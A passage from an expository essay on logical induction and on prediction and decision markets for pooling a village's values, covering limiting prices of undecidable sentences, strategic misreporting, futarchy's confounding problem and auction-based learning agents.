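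A sentence A and its negation don't need that proof, because exactly one of them is true in every world. The table shows what happens to a trader who makes the same trade every day.

| Daily trade | Net worth after n days if A is true | Net worth after n days if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A at $0.30 and not-A at $0.60 | $0.10n | $0.10n |
| Buy A at $0.30 | $0.70n | −$0.30n |
| Sell A at $0.30 | −$0.70n | $0.30n |
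| Buy A at $0.70 | $0.30n | −$0.70n |
| Sell A at $0.70 | −$0.30n | $0.70n |

The first trade exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep setting prices for A and not-A that sum to 0.9. Each of the other trades can lose without limit in some world, and if A is undecidable, that world always remains possible. A trader could limit its losses by stopping after a few days, but that would also limit its gains. A trader can therefore make a sure profit when the prices of A and not-A don't sum to 1, but not just because A is priced at 0.3 when someone else would have priced it at 0.7.

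### How the algorithm finds its prices

To show that logical inductors exist, the paper builds one out of a trading firm and a market maker. The firm goes through a numbered list of all the efficient traders and takes on one more each day. It doesn't know how much money any of them needs to risk, so it runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than its budget in any possible world. The copy of trader k with a budget of $b gets a weight of

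2^(−k−b)

in the firm's combined order. These weights total 1, and multiplying each by its budget and adding up gives $2, which is the most the firm can ever lose.

The market maker then looks for prices that limit what the firm can gain from its order. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. The market maker searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most $2^(−n) on day n, and so at most $1 over all days.

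If an efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies would have unlimited gains. The firm owns a fixed share of that copy and can lose at most $2 on all the others, so the firm's gains would be unlimited too. But the firm's gains stay below $1, so no such trader exists. By the same arithmetic, the copy of trader k with a budget of $b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. That limit is $12 for the first trader with a $1 budget and $24,576 for the tenth with a $3 budget, so traders late in the list can make large gains before the market has to respond to them.

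Continuity also lets a logical inductor price claims about itself. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other, the market maker could find no price at which the trader would stop trading. A continuous trader must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. In the circularity Nesov conceded, the value market's price would instead help to confirm itself, like the price of a sentence that is true if its price is *above* 50 cents. Traders could be content with a price near $1 or near $0, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that some stable price exists.

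### What trading does to an undecidable sentence

The price of every sentence, decidable or not, eventually converges. If a sentence's price kept swinging between 30 and 70 cents, a trader who never held more than one share could buy at 30, sell at 70, and make 40 cents on each swing.

The limiting prices also form a probability measure over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refuted sentences a limiting price of 0. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Prices begin to reflect some logical relationships well before the limit. For example, if someone can efficiently list groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, each group's prices will come to sum to about 3, possibly long before anyone can tell which three are true.

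The price of an undecidable sentence cannot converge to 0 or 1. Suppose it sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit, and so would its net worth in the worlds where the sentence is true. The paper uses the same kind of reasoning to derive a minimum price. If the shortest program that prints the sentence is κ bits long, the limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant, and at most 1 minus that amount. When κ is 20, this excludes roughly the bottom and top C millionths of the range, so prices of 0.3 and 0.7 are both well within the bounds.

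All of these theorems are about the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are replaced with nonsense on any finite number of days. There is also no computable formula for how long the price of a provable sentence will take to get close to $1. So the theorems give no guarantee to a village that has to decide about a bridge by the spring.

### A trader who insists on 30 cents

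According to the paper, the algorithm's running time depends heavily on how one numbers the traders. The limiting price of an undecidable sentence can also depend on which traders are included. We can calculate how much by adding one trader to the firm that follows a fixed rule. When the price of an undecidable sentence A is p dollars, this trader buys 0.3 − p shares if the price is below 30 cents and sells p − 0.3 shares if it is above.

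1. Value everyone's holdings by giving a weight of 30 per cent to a world where A is true and 70 per cent to one where it is false. A share is then worth 30 cents, so the stubborn trader gains (0.3 − p)² each day.
2. The market maker keeps the combined gains of the firm and the stubborn trader below $1 in every world. The firm never loses more than $2 in any possible world. On this valuation, the stubborn trader's gains must therefore stay below $3 for ever.
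3. Infinitely many squares can have a total below 3 only if they shrink towards zero, so the price of A converges to exactly 0.3.

The result is still a logical inductor. On the same valuation, the firm gains less than $1. Since it loses at most $2 where A is false, it gains less than $8 where A is true. By similar arithmetic, it gains less than $2.29 where A is false. Its gains are limited whether A is true or false, so no efficient trader exploits these prices.

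The argument does not depend on the number 0.3. A trader who insisted on 0.7 would produce another logical inductor, equally immune to exploitation, whose price would permanently differ from this one's. The argument also extends to any finite set of sentences, provided the stubborn trader gives some weight to every combination of truth values that the proofs never rule out. The initial set of traders does not affect the limiting prices of decidable sentences, but it can change those of undecidable sentences as much as coherence allows.

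Wentworth reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. In the original algorithm, the firm trades with a market maker rather than a real trader. He proved that the prices of any logical inductor, however it computes them, are also the prices of an ordinary market that contains every efficient trader and one extra trader who takes the other side of all their orders. The extra trader would go bankrupt if anyone could exploit the prices. Since nobody can, the other traders' combined gains are limited, and the extra trader can cover them with a large enough budget. How much money everyone starts with and who the extra trader is remain open questions.

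That freedom can affect decisions. Garrabrant points out that the numbering of the traders can make an agent that relies on a logical inductor take $5 when it could have taken $10. If the agent never takes the $10, it may never get the evidence that would correct the traders who expect that choice to go badly.

### What would stand in for a proof

Each world in the value market should be a complete schedule of the Qs that the village might finally adopt, rather than a possible future. A share in "bridge" would then be worth 57p in a schedule that gives the bridge a Q of 0.57. If the worlds were possible futures, agreeing that a playground is better than nothing would not constrain any prices, because a future with no playground would still be possible.

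The framework in *Logical Induction* can also price quantities between 0 and 1, by breaking them into sentences such as "the quantity is above 0.3". It doesn't have to be about mathematics. It needs basic claims that can be true or false and a process that asserts things about them over time, and the paper suggests the bits of a webcam image as a non-mathematical example.

| Logical induction | Value market |
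|---|---|
| Sentence | A claim about the village's Q, such as "the bridge's Q is above 0.5" |
| Proof | The village's acceptance of a comparison |
| Possible world | A schedule of Qs that fits everything accepted so far |
| Trader | A villager, or a program trading on the villager's behalf |
| Starting weight | Budget |

The second row is the weak one, because villagers change their minds, while the list of proofs only grows and never contradicts itself if the axioms are consistent. If the villagers accept comparisons by majority vote, the results can form a cycle, and then no schedule fits them all. The criterion doesn't visibly fail when this happens. Any prices would satisfy it, because no possible worlds are left in which a trader could have unlimited net worth.

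Requiring unanimity removes the cycles, since each villager's ranking has none. Mongin's theorems still apply, because people who disagree about the facts can all agree on a set of comparisons that no acceptable group P and Q would satisfy. The list would have to leave out comparisons that depend on disputed facts.

Suppose the village manages to draw up such a list. It can build a bridge, build a playground or do neither, and the belief market assigns these options probabilities P of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Three kinds of constraint would then apply to the value market.

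The simplest is additivity. The exchange could enforce it without a judge by always offering to buy or sell a full set of the three contracts for £1.

Everyone agrees that the playground is better than doing neither, so the playground's Q divided by 0.25 must exceed the Q for neither divided by 0.50. Twice the playground's Q must therefore exceed the Q for neither. Suppose the market quotes 0.25 for the bridge, 0.20 for the playground and 0.55 for neither. A trader can buy two playground shares for 40p and sell one share in neither for 55p. She keeps the 15p difference and holds a portfolio worth more than zero in every permitted schedule.

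The 0.25 and 0.50 in that inequality come from the belief market, which can also constrain some value prices more tightly. If nobody cares about trains when the village builds nothing, "neither, with trains" and "neither, without trains" must be equally desirable, so their Qs must be in the same ratio as their Ps. When the belief market gives trains a 60 per cent chance in that case, the version with trains gets 60 per cent of the Q for neither, and any news about the railway moves both value prices.

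None of this says how good the bridge is. Both of the following schedules satisfy all the constraints.

| | Bridge | Playground | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Q in Ana's schedule | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Desirability in Ana's schedule | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Q in Ben's schedule | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Desirability in Ben's schedule | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

### Whether partial constraints are enough

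One can argue that nobody should ask for more than this. Logical induction also leaves undecidable sentences open, and few people would count that against it as an account of mathematical reasoning. Nesov only needs value aggregation to be no harder than belief aggregation, and on this view both constrain some answers and leave others open. The constraints may also be enough to act on. For example, if the village can afford only the playground, every permitted schedule recommends building it.

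The market might also predict the villagers' conclusions before they deliberate. The paper compares a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to begin trusting the rest. Given an efficiently generated sequence of theorems, the market learns to price the nth theorem close to $1 by day n, however long its proof is. Similarly, a trader who noticed that the village always ends up preferring quiet evenings to late ones could make money on the next such question before anyone had debated it.

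More comparisons would shrink the free part. Suppose the villagers agree that the bridge is better than nothing but worse than the playground. They can ask whether the bridge is better than a lottery with an even chance of nothing or the playground, then adjust the odds and ask again. Each answer halves the range in which the bridge's value could lie, so five answers would narrow it to about 3 per cent of the original range.

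But the village has to supply those answers. If Ana and Ben give different ones, the list will contain neither, and some other procedure must choose between them before the market has anything to enforce. The list therefore provides no constraints on the questions people disagree about, which are the ones the village wanted a method of aggregation for. Mathematicians can usually work around an undecidable sentence, but the village still has to decide about the bridge.

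Traders' budgets determine whatever the constraints leave open about prices. Suppose Ana and Ben are Kelly bettors who trade on their own schedules, so that each market price is the budget-weighted average of their individual prices.

| Budgets | Desirability of the bridge | Desirability of the playground | Desirability of neither | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana £60, Ben £40 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 0.76 | Bridge |
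| Ana £40, Ben £60 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 0.84 | Playground |

Both sets of prices add up, respect the agreed comparison and allow nobody a sure profit. No later ruling on the bridge will transfer money between the villagers. Ana might still win money if she is better at predicting which comparisons the village will accept, and her winnings would give her more say over the bridge too.

Aggregating values is therefore less like aggregating beliefs than it looks. Both kinds of market leave some claims undetermined, but in the value market these could be most of the claims the villagers argue about.

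### Bets that don't rely on a list of proofs

Another response is to stop treating the list as the source of truth. In the blog post *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir objects that logical induction takes a formal theory for granted and so cannot explain why anyone should trust that theory. He would like the explanation to be that logic makes a lot of money on the market.

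His own scheme begins with claims about facts. A contract on "Bob will die" can pay when Bob dies. A contract on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 at once, to be returned if he dies. Claims that mix "some" and "all" are harder. For example, an endless grid could have one black square at the bottom of the first column, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, with all other squares white. The claim "some column is all black" is false, because every column has white squares above its black ones. But in the bottom-left block of 10 by 10 squares, column 10 is all black, and in the block of 100 by 100, column 100 is. A contract that paid according to ever larger blocks would therefore always pay as if the claim were true.

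Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, prove that no computable payout rule of this general kind can work for all sentences once they have four alternating layers of "some" and "all". They replace the payout with a game, which traders in their market pay for the right to play. In its simplest form, the holder of the contract names a column, the issuer then names a height, and the holder wins $1 if that square is black. Here the issuer always wins by naming the height just above the column's last black square.

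The post argues that prices in such a market approach $1 for any sentence whose holder has a computable winning strategy, and $0 for any sentence whose issuer has one. Pallavi Sudhir doesn't know what happens to the prices of the remaining sentences, but he suspects they may depend on the order in which the market lists its traders. The starting weights seem to matter again, even without the list of proofs.

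The village could try to argue about the bridge in this form. Ben names a complaint, and Ana wins if she can name a change to the plan that meets it. But deciding whether she has won means asking Ben if he is satisfied, whereas each of Pallavi Sudhir's games ends with a square that anyone can look at.

He ends the post with questions that have no such square, like whether Bob is responsible for a murder. He suggests that people care about the answer because it correlates with things they can observe, such as whether the murder rate would fall if Bob went to jail. A market might therefore price a subjective claim by how useful it is for predicting other things, although he presents this as work still to do. In the village example, the price of "a lively village is better" would depend on how much it helps predict who moves in, who moves out and how often people complain. Ana and Ben could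 agree on all these predictions and still want different villages.

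## Whether traders would reveal their values honestly

The traders in a logical inductor are programs that follow fixed rules. But Ana and Ben can choose how to trade, so they may misrepresent their values to get a village they like better.

In the belief market, pretending costs money. Suppose Ana gives the station a 0.8 chance and trades with Hanson's automated market maker, with b at £100. If she moves the forecast to 0.95 instead of 0.8, her expected earnings fall by

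£100 × [0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05)] = £13.98

She can't avoid this loss, because the railway's decision doesn't depend on her forecast. A value contract that never settles doesn't impose this loss. If the contract pays its own closing price, she loses money on a false trade only if other traders push the price back.

### An exaggeration that pays

Suppose the village has decided to build its bridge at one of three sites. Site A is next to Ana's shop, site C is by the woods, and site B is halfway between them. Ana and Ben think the three sites are equally likely, so each site has a P of 1/3. Ana's Qs for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Ben's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The village averages the two reports with equal weights and picks the site with the highest desirability, which here is the one with the highest pooled Q. The last two columns give the true desirability of the result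 to each villager.

| Reports | Pooled Q for A, B and C | Site chosen | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ana reports 1, 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | A | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben reports 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.55 | C | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 | A or C, by coin toss | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If Ben is honest, Ana gets 1.5 by exaggerating and 1.2 by telling the truth. If he exaggerates, she gets 0.9 by exaggerating too and 0.3 by telling the truth. Ben faces the same choice, so both exaggerate and end up worse off than with site B. Broome's selfish twins were in the same position.

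Ana can also win site A with a less obvious lie. If Ben is honest, she can report 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, which looks like the report of someone who likes site A a little more than she does. She could widen the gaps between the values in her Q without lying by moving the zero of her utilities, but only as far as 0.571, 0.429 and 0, and site B would still win.

A geometric pool is easier to manipulate, because one person can veto a site by reporting zero for it. If Ana reports 1, 0, 0, site A gets all of the pooled Q. If both people exaggerate this way in favor of different sites, every site gets zero and the pool is undefined.

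With only two sites to choose from, each villager would do best to put all of her Q on the one she prefers. The pool would then be a vote weighted by budgets, and would not show how strongly anyone felt. Ngo originally proposed voting on values.

### What a better rule could achieve

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no voting rule removes this problem in general. Their theorem covers rules that always pick exactly one option, allow at least three options to win, and work for any rankings people might have. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting her ranking under such a rule, one person is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which people report numbers or make trades. Unless such a procedure has a dictator, somebody will sometimes have no strategy that is best whatever the others do. The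 value market is a procedure of this kind if its prices determine the decision and the traders care only about the decision.

The village could avoid the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. If sites A, B and C lie in that order along a river and everyone prefers sites nearer to her favourite, the village can ask people for their favourites and choose the middle one. With only two villagers, the village would add a fixed vote for B. If Ana names A and Ben names C, the middle vote is B. Ana can't gain by naming another site, because the result would either stay at B or move to C. But tastes in bridges, playgrounds and libraries don't fall along a line like this.

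Another way to discourage lying is to draw one ballot at random and let it decide. Under this lottery voting, which Ngo borrowed from Newberry and Ord, Ana's ballot matters only if the village draws it, so she may as well name her true favourite. The result is a coin toss between A and C, worth 0.9 to each villager, the same as when both lie. They could agree beforehand to vote for B, but Ngo notes that people who can bargain gain by starting from extreme positions, because others then concede more.

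Payments can also make it in each person's interest to report honestly. The standard scheme in economics charges each person what her report costs everyone else. Suppose a point of desirability is worth £100 to both villagers. Without Ana, Ben would get site C, worth £150 to him. Her honest report moves the bridge to B, which costs him £30. Site B is worth £120 to her, so she is left with £90 after paying the £30. If she exaggerates and gets site A, worth £150 to her, she pays the £120 it costs Ben and is left with only £30. The payments must leave the village or be returned in a way that doesn't depend on people's reports. The scheme also adds up utilities in pounds, which assumes that a pound matters equally to both villagers.

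### Forecasters who care about the decision

People can have reasons to lie about beliefs too, even if they all want the same thing. Chambers and colleagues study a group that averages its members' reported probabilities and divides an investment between two outcomes in the same proportions. Everyone has logarithmic utility for the group's wealth, and each member wants the group to act on her own belief. Suppose Ana thinks the station has a 0.8 chance of reopening and Ben thinks 0.6. If Ana reports 0.8, Ben can bring the average down to 0.6 by reporting 0.4. She then raises her report and he lowers his until she reaches 1 and he reaches 0.2. The average is then 0.6, as Ben wanted, but he has reported that the station will probably stay closed when he believes it will probably reopen.

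With three outcomes, exaggerating can leave both people worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one person gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Honest reports would average 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In equilibrium, each person exaggerates the probability of the outcome that only she thinks possible, and the average becomes 1/3 for each outcome, though both would have preferred the honest average.

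When people differ in tastes as well as beliefs, the result is closer to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's. Chambers and colleagues report a 2020 theorem by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont about rules that choose a plan for every state of the world. If such a rule respects unanimity and nobody can gain by lying, each state must have a dictator who alone decides what happens in it.

Traders expect to lose money when they bet against their beliefs, but they will do it if they stand to gain more elsewhere. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will hire a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if she hires it. Suppose he thinks the chance of rain is 0.4, and the mayor will hire the hall if he reports more than 0.5.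 Under the logarithmic rule with b at £100, reporting slightly more than 0.5 costs him about £2 on average, so he will lie if the kickback is £20.

Boutilier proposes choosing payments so that the payment and the expert's benefit from the decision add up to an ordinary scoring rule. Here the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra £20 whenever she uses the park. He would then have no reason to prefer the hall, and the scoring rule would reward accuracy as usual. If the mayor knows the forecaster's interests only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier derives limits on how far he will misreport and how much she can lose.

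To use this remedy, the village would need to know what a bridge is worth to Ana, and she would have a reason to overstate it. The village could instead rely on other traders, as long as the contract settles. If Ana pushes the station's price away from what the evidence supports, they can profit by pushing it back, and she loses money to them at settlement.

### Bets on options that nobody takes

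Hanson's futarchy is an example of a decision market, which cancels the bets on every option but the one chosen. The value contract that pays 1p a point works the same way.

Cancelling bets can reward lying even if the traders don't care about the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert thinks A's chance is really 70 per cent and agrees about B. If she says so, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the expert earns nothing for correcting A's price. If she also pushes B's price below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and cancels the bets on B. She then profits from her correction and loses nothing for lying about B.

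Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable if the manager always takes the option that looks best. They found a way to make a single expert reveal the best option, but no scoring rule makes a whole series of traders report honestly. Chen and colleagues restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each expert's score by the chance of the option that the manager takes. If the manager takes option a with probability d and the usual expected score for the forecast about a is s, the expert expects

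d × (s/d) = s

from that forecast. The chance of each option cancels out, so she can't gain by changing it. The table applies this to the developers, with a logarithmic rule and b at £100. The expert's lie lowers B's price to 69 per cent.

| How the manager chooses | Expert's expected profit if honest | Expert's expected profit if she lies about B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the developer who looks better | £0.00 | £2.16 |
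| The better-looking one 95 per cent of the time, with adjusted scores | £2.16 | −£0.91 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can be strictly the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will certainly not take. Any forecast would earn both experts the same expected payment, so no payment rule can make each expert strictly prefer to report her own forecast.

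Randomising has two drawbacks. The manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, and smaller chances of doing so require larger payments. If she hires A on the 5 per cent chance and A finishes on time, she owes the honest expert £308. If A is late, the expert owes her £575. At a 1 per cent chance, both sums would be five times as large. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) mentions both drawbacks as reasons to look for alternatives. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more experts against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker then takes the option with the best forecast from any of them. The paper proves that this leads to the right choice in every equilibrium, without randomising.

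Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care who gets the job. Ana does care about the bridge, and their adjustment removes only the reward the market itself gives her for steering the decision. A commenter on a blog post about futarchy suspected that a rich trader could buy the decision he wanted. Bets on the options he blocked would never settle, so better-informed traders could not win his money by being right about them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for people to raise the price of their own proposals without a matching increase in their value, and concludes that a robust system needs human reviewers.

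### Whether conditional prices measure effects

The villagers want to know what building a bridge would cause. Even if every trader is honest, a conditional price estimates only what to expect if they build one. These can differ, as they did when the villagers would build only after a hint from the railway. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, argued that this difference could lead a society governed by futarchy to make the wrong decision.

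*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, revives the argument. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. A market on whether someone will die, conditional on a high vitamin D level, would reflect the correlation rather than the vitamin's effect.

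Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that this problem remains even if prices alone make the decision. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip the coin whose contract costs more, pay $1 on that contract if the coin lands heads, and cancel bets on the other coin. Suppose traders expect to learn which way coin B lands before the market closes. Someone who buys coin B's contract at 90 cents makes 10 cents if the coin always lands heads. If it always lands tails, the contract's price collapses, the organisers flip coin A, and the buyer gets her money back. Coin B's contract therefore costs more at first, although coin B is slightly less likely to land heads.

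Dynomight adds a theorem that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the market cancels bets below some price. The reasoning resembles the proof by Chen and colleagues. Two people who agree about everything that will happen if the bets go ahead will pay the same price, even if they disagree about what would happen otherwise.

Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real market, and traders did bid coin B far above coin A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that early prices were biased. By the close, however, the truth was out and the prices were right. Dynomight then proposed a version in which prices could be wrong even at the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about coin B. If U is the price of coin B's contract before either happens, a buyer breaks even when

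0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

which makes U about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organisers flip coin B, which is the worse choice.

Hanson agrees about this case too, but says the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone makes the decision. He thinks practical systems can avoid this by announcing when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is open, the market should include "wait" as an option. In the coin example, waiting for the truth would give a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.836 chance of heads. Coin B's price was high because it included some of the value of waiting.

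In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also proposes that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise accept, since skipping a good change is usually less harmful than making a bad one. This should improve the estimates of what happens without a change, but he concedes that the estimates for accepted changes could still be biased. A reader asked whether even that improvement would require markets conditional on the rejection being random.

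Hanson and Dynomight now agree about the coins and mainly disagree about how often real decisions resemble them. The village could reduce the risk by announcing a minute in advance and using the prices at that minute to decide whether to build. Those prices would already reflect any earlier hint from the railway, and a later hint could not affect the decision. But the village could not treat prices from a month earlier as estimates of what a bridge would do. Q divided by P has the same problem, because it also reflects what traders would infer from the news that a bridge will be built.

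### Auctions for whole plans

Ngo wanted auctions for actions because a plan needs all its parts, while a forecaster can profit from predicting just one. Suppose the bridge needs a permit, foundations and a path. If the village decided each part in a separate market, Ana could win the first two and get a bridge with no path to it. Ngo also worried that choosing the plan with the highest claimed value encourages everyone to inflate their claims, whereas in an auction, a bidder who inflates her plan's value has to pay for it.

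Oesterheld and colleagues run such an auction among computer programs. In each round, an agent faces a new set of options.

1. Each program recommends one option and promises a reward between 0 and 1.
2. Its bid is the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is smaller.
3. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as an estimate of the reward.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
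5. Every program receives a small allowance.

A program that promises 0.9 but delivers 0.6 loses 0.3 each time it wins at its full bid, until it can no longer afford to win. If it promised 0.6, it could keep bidding forever. The allowances let programs that have run low on money bid again. Each program's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. As a result, the agent's estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run, and it permanently ignores a program only after testing it and finding its promises too high. If an option can be efficiently shown to yield a reward of at least a certain amount, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average.

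The theory's guarantees, like those of logical induction, apply only in the long run. In the paper's example of an allowance, program i receives 1/(t × i²) in round t. At that rate, the second program on the list could save enough to bid 0.6 after six rounds, but the fifth would need about 1.8 million rounds.

The theory uses only the reward from the option taken, so it doesn't need conditional prices for the others. It doesn't separate causes from correlations. The agent learns from whatever has followed its choices. When the environment predicts what the agent will do, the agent generally treats its own choice as evidence, as in Jeffrey's theory.

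The programs follow fixed rules, but people would bid strategically. If Ana expected a reward of 0.8 and thought the next-highest bid would be 0.5, she would bid just over 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the winner could instead pay the second-highest bid, the usual way to remove the incentive to underbid. They add that auctions for combinations of items could coordinate several decisions, which a plan with many parts requires.

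None of these auctions determines what the reward should be. The environment supplies a number after each choice, which the theory takes as given. If the village builds a bridge, somebody has to decide whether the winning bidder receives Ana's 90, Ben's 10 or some mixture. An auction can reward honest claims about which plan will score well, but the village must first combine its values to define the score.

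Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe a market in which the winner of each round buys the right to act from the previous winner, collects any reward, and sells the right to the next winner. They suggest replacing the fixed reward with "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want. The reward would then depend on many people's preferences, which they think could help train AI systems on feedback from people who disagree.

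For a shared good, though, bidding one's own money tempts people to understate its value to them, the opposite of the temptation in the value market. Suppose a builder needs £100 for the bridge, and Ana and Ben each value it at £80. They would gladly pay the £100 together, but each would rather bid £20 and let the other bid £80. If both bid £20, the bridge doesn't get built.
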